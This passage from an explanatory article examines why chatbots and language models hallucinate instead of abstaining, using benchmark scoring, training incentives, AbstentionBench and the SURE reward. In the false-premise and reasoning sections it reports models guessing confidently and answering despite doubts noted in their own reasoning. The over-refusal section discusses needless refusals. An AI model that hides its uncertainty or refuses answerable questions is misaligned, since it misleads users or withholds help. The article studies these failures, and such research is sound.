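| Cause | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant enough | 38.8 |
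| The answer came from a different source with different details | 32.7 |
| The response had the wrong format | 9.2 |
| The model's own reasoning overrode the evidence | 8.2 |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5 |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3 |
| The model confused dates or gave old information | 1.8 |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5 |

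The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors, and misreading accounts for very few. The merchant sailors example belongs to the second group, where the chatbot reported its source accurately but the source was about a slightly different question.

The categories are rough. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and confusion over dates was often classed as "different source". The first two rows also don't describe the search engine alone, because the model helps to word the query and choose the page. Hu and colleagues found that the strongest models usually had the right page but followed a conflicting one, and some of the "different source" errors may be of this kind.

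Citations were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its responses and ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84.7% and ranked third. HalluHard also showed that a citation can be real and still not support the claim. Chatbots probably differ in how often they cite the BBC as much for legal reasons as for technical ones, since the BBC forbids many AI companies from collecting its pages. Chatbots that never cited the BBC could still find most of the answers elsewhere.

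### Questions with one false detail

On four of the days, Suzgun and colleagues also altered one detail in each US and Canada question. For example, a BBC article had reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation". The options included 53%, which was now wrong, and "Insufficient information to answer".

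Four chatbots answered 100 of these questions each. They had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days.

| Chatbot | Flagged or corrected the false detail (%) | Chose the right option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

GPT-5's 19% is close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. Spotting the false detail and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Grok 4 often chose the right option without mentioning the false detail, while Claude often pointed it out in its reasoning and then chose an option that assumed it was true. In a conversation, such a remark would at least warn the user, so Claude may be more useful than its score of 46% indicates.

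The format probably made the results worse. The published examples include no option for reporting an error in the question, and a model that detects one may not choose "Insufficient information" to report it. Gemini 3 Flash corrected most of the false premises in (QA)² when it could write freely, although those questions were not about the day's news. The ordinary questions also lacked the sixth option, so the audit doesn't show how often the chatbots would choose it needlessly. The collapse suggests a serious weakness in the February 2026 versions, but it isn't a good estimate of the error rate that ordinary users would see.

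### What changing facts require

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which team Lionel Messi plays for, and its training data end while he was still in Paris. A reliable answer requires five abilities:

1. **Knowing the date.** The weights contain no clock, so the system has to supply today's date. Suzgun and colleagues put it in every question, which real users rarely do.
2. **Noticing that the fact may have changed.** Footballers change teams, so the model should search even if it has a confident answer and the question doesn't include the word "now". It has no such reason to check where Messi was born.
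3. **Finding and dating evidence.** The date on a page is not enough, since a new article may describe an old match. The system has to establish when the fact itself was true.
4. **Resolving conflict.** Pages about Paris and pages about Miami can both be accurate for their time. The model should choose Miami because Messi moved there later, whatever its memory favours and whichever page comes last in the prompt. It should then apply the change to related facts, such as his league.
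5. **Saying how current the answer is.** The answer should give the date of the evidence. If the search finds only old pages, the chatbot should tell the user so, because the team may have changed again.

A system that is good at each of the five steps can still fail often. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed for only 77% of questions.

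## How scoring and training reward guessing

Most tests give a model no credit for abstaining when it can't answer correctly, and developers use those tests to compare and improve their models.

### Why a guess always pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are

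guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know" = 0

If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, it would get about ten points and give about 3,640 wrong answers. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would get no points and rank lower.

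*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that article, proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. This is because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, while an abstention has none. The same holds for a system with a search engine when its search is inconclusive.

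"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also examines ten tests that popular leaderboards use, and nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions written by experts) and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patches pass a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses to real chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer.

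The proof concerns incentives, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing a test's scoring made models guess less. OpenAI acknowledges in its article that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Tests can cause them only indirectly, when developers train or select models to score well on them.

### A penalty that depends on a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in every question and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

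p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.3 can then expect 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from answering, so it should abstain. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, which is a misprint.) The table gives the expected score for other cases:

| Confidence | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
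|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Some hallucination tests already had such penalties too. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions and used in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench. They argue that another specialist hallucination test would change little while the tests that developers care about most still reward guessing.

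A model is behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates, without asking the model to state its confidence. The scoring rule makes abstaining worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model's confidence accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 30% of the time, it will still answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 1.8 points per question.

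### How three tests score abstention

SQuAD 2.0, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience give different scores for the same behaviour:

| Test | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answer in the passage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, no answer in the passage | – | 0 | 1 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The SQuAD 2.0 rows show exact match; F1 can also give partial credit for a wrong span. If a system's best span has probability p of being right and the question has probability q of being unanswerable, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores q. When p is 0.4 and q is 0.3, the system scores higher on average by answering, even though its answer will probably be wrong. SQuAD 2.0 therefore rewards a system for recognising that a passage lacks the answer, but not for abstaining when it is unsure which span is right.

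SimpleQA separates right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but a ranking by accuracy ignores the difference between the last two. OpenAI published these percentages for two of its 2025 models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%), but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers (75% against 26%). If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, the two models tie when 22 − 26k = 24 − 75k, which gives k ≈ 0.04. Any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The tie corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better model for anyone who would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer with a 4% chance of being right.

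Models take AA-Omniscience without access to search. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and its penalty for a wrong answer matches a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a second measure:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions, so it can be high for a model that is seldom wrong. A model with 90% right answers, 9% wrong answers and 1% abstentions has a rate of 90%. A model with 20% right answers, 40% wrong answers and 40% abstentions has a lower rate, 50%, although it is wrong more than four times as often.

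bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news article, explains this for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy in April 2026 (57%) but a hallucination rate of 86%. The rate applies to the other 43% of questions, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of the whole test. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 therefore leads Carbon by about nine points on accuracy but trails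 it by eight on net score. The two models change order at a confidence threshold of about 35%.

Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate than Carbon, so Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confuses the two measures when it describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. The scores do not seem to depend on models having memorised the test, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

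Some mainstream rankings now count abstention as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in its main index of model ability. A separate Artificial Analysis index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline to answer.

### How training produces guesses

Models would make up answers even if every test penalised errors, because of the way they first learn from text. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing two tasks: giving a valid answer, and judging whether a given answer is valid. Their argument has three steps:

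1. Take a set of valid answers from the training text and mix them with an equal number of random wrong ones.
2. Use the language model to sort them. An answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers.
3. The share of answers that this method mislabels sets a minimum for the model's own error rate:

   error rate ≥ 2 × share mislabelled − V/E − δ

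Here V is the number of valid responses to a question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated. Training on text tends to keep δ small. For a birthday, V/E is also small, because there are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. If the model can't tell right dates from wrong ones, it mislabels half of them, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

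The number of such questions depends on how often facts appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items that appear once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item is not in the sample.

This minimum applies to a model that has only been trained on text. It does not apply to a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know", which would never make anything up. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but it can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

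Reinforcement learning, which makes responses with high rewards more likely, can treat abstention as an error. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, use a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. Each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

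Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model answers a hard question four times, with one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know":

| Response | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Each wrong guess | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
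| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, training discourages them and "I don't know" equally. The three guesses have an average advantage of 0.19, so guessing becomes more common. A one-point penalty lowers that average to −0.10, and training then favours abstention.

### AbstentionBench

To find out how often models abstain when they should, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. The datasets cover six scenarios:

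| Scenario | Example | One of the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Known Unknown Questions |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | (QA)² |
| Stale | What is the audience score of a series' latest season? | FreshQA |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | CoCoNot |
| Underspecified context | What does the university hold every February? (The passage doesn't say.) | SQuAD 2.0 |
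| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | SituatedQA |

They marked a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They used only the SituatedQA questions that depend on place, because those that depend on time usually have several answers rather than none. They also removed the background information from questions in three mathematics and science tests and kept the originals for comparison.

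Abstention here includes asking for clarification, correcting a false premise, adding a clear warning, or answering each possible reading of the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, judged whether each response did any of these. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time, but its instructions included whether the question called for abstention, which could have influenced those judgments.

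The main measure is recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The table compares it with the accuracy of the models' answers to answerable questions, both averaged over the datasets:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
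| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B | 80 | 43 |

Model size made little difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall was only two points higher. The type of question mattered much more. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient details removed.

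SQuAD 2.0 is one of the easier formats in this respect, because the prompt tells the model to use only the passage, an instruction real users seldom add. In the published example, the passage describes University of Chicago events in January, May and summer, and Qwen2.5 correctly answered that the passage mentions no event held every February.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

The last two pairs in the table each compare an ordinary model with a version trained to reason at length before it answers. Accuracy rose by three points for the Llama model and five for Qwen2.5, while recall fell by 20 and 28 points. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the two models lost 30% and 39% of their recall.

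Abstention recall fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its answers became more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

The models often identified the problem in their reasoning and answered anyway. One question asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, without giving the ladder's length or any other speed. The model s1.1 identified the missing length, tried several values, and then chose 6√2 metres per second from the list of options. When asked only "How many bolts in total does it take?", it assumed that the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. A user shown only the final answer would not see the doubts in the reasoning.

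The large drops do not show how much of the damage comes from reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek model in the test learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reinforcement learning more directly with Tülu 3, a series of open models saved after each stage of training:

| Stage | Recall, 8B model | Recall, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before these stages | 44 | 49 |
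| Imitating good responses | 43 | 57 |
| Learning from preferences | 53 | 67 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 51 | 66 |

The last stage lowered recall by only one or two points, and preference training raised it by about ten. Some of Tülu's training examples came from a dataset that is also in AbstentionBench, so its recall may be inflated. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had about the same recall as the ordinary models. A large drop is therefore not inevitable, although o1 has no published counterpart without reasoning training to compare it with directly.

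Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that precede the conversation. In it, they told the model to respond "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question false premises and unclear requests instead of guessing what the user meant. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, and few of the additional abstentions were unjustified. The researchers regard the prompt as a practical aid that does not improve models' ability to reason about uncertainty.

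### Rewarding a model for stopping

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues reported that reasoning models needed at most about 25% of their reasoning on unanswerable questions to identify the missing information. The models spent much of the rest repeatedly trying to solve them.

They compared this with 83 people who judged whether questions were answerable and then either answered them or explained what was missing. People took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The reasoning models wrote at least as much for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones and abstained less accurately than people, even when prompted to stop if information was missing. The ordinary versions of most of the same models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

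Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward called SURE. One part rewards the correct outcome, which is abstention when the question is unanswerable, and another penalises reasoning that continues after the model has established whether anything important is missing. They used it to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7%, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions.

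The training and test questions differed but came from the same two collections, AbstentionBench and a set of school mathematics problems with one detail removed. The result shows that small models can both reason and abstain. It is weaker evidence that abstention would transfer to new kinds of question or to the largest models.

### Do penalties cause needless refusals?

One objection to penalising errors is that models will refuse questions they could have answered. In the first AA-Omniscience results from Jackson and colleagues, a program that always responded "I don't know" would have scored zero and ranked fourth, because only three models scored above zero.

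The penalty itself does not favour excessive caution, though. The expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), so a model loses as much by abstaining when its chance of being right is 10 percentage points above the threshold as by answering when it is 10 below. With t = 0.75, either mistake lowers the expected score by 0.4 points. A model refuses needlessly when it underestimates its chance of being right, or when its developer applies a stricter threshold than the test's. Publishing accuracy next to the net score, as Artificial Analysis does, makes it easy to spot a model that refuses too much.

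Evidence on needless refusals is mixed. AbstentionBench measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified, and found it close to 100% on most datasets. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, as in the three tests that Kirichenko and colleagues altered, 97% of its abstentions are justified. If only 5% are unanswerable, 65% are justified. In the experiments with false premises, some methods for catching bad questions also led models to reject many good ones.

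Another objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, and that this harm varies too much between users and applications to calculate. They respond that a stated threshold is fair even if someone picked it at random, because every model is given the rule in advance. A single model can adapt to stated thresholds and be the best at all of them, whereas with a hidden threshold the choice of penalty can decide which model ranks first, as with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1.

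Stating a confidence threshold works better in tests than in conversations, because users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. The developer then has to choose a default, and a model that follows thresholds well in a test may be given a poor default in use. Setting the threshold after training, as Zhang and colleagues did with their probe, at least lets the developer adjust that default.

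Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. A date that is off by a day is penalized as heavily as one off by a century. Their rule has no separate score for a clarifying question or a partial answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, although either may help the user more than "I don't know".
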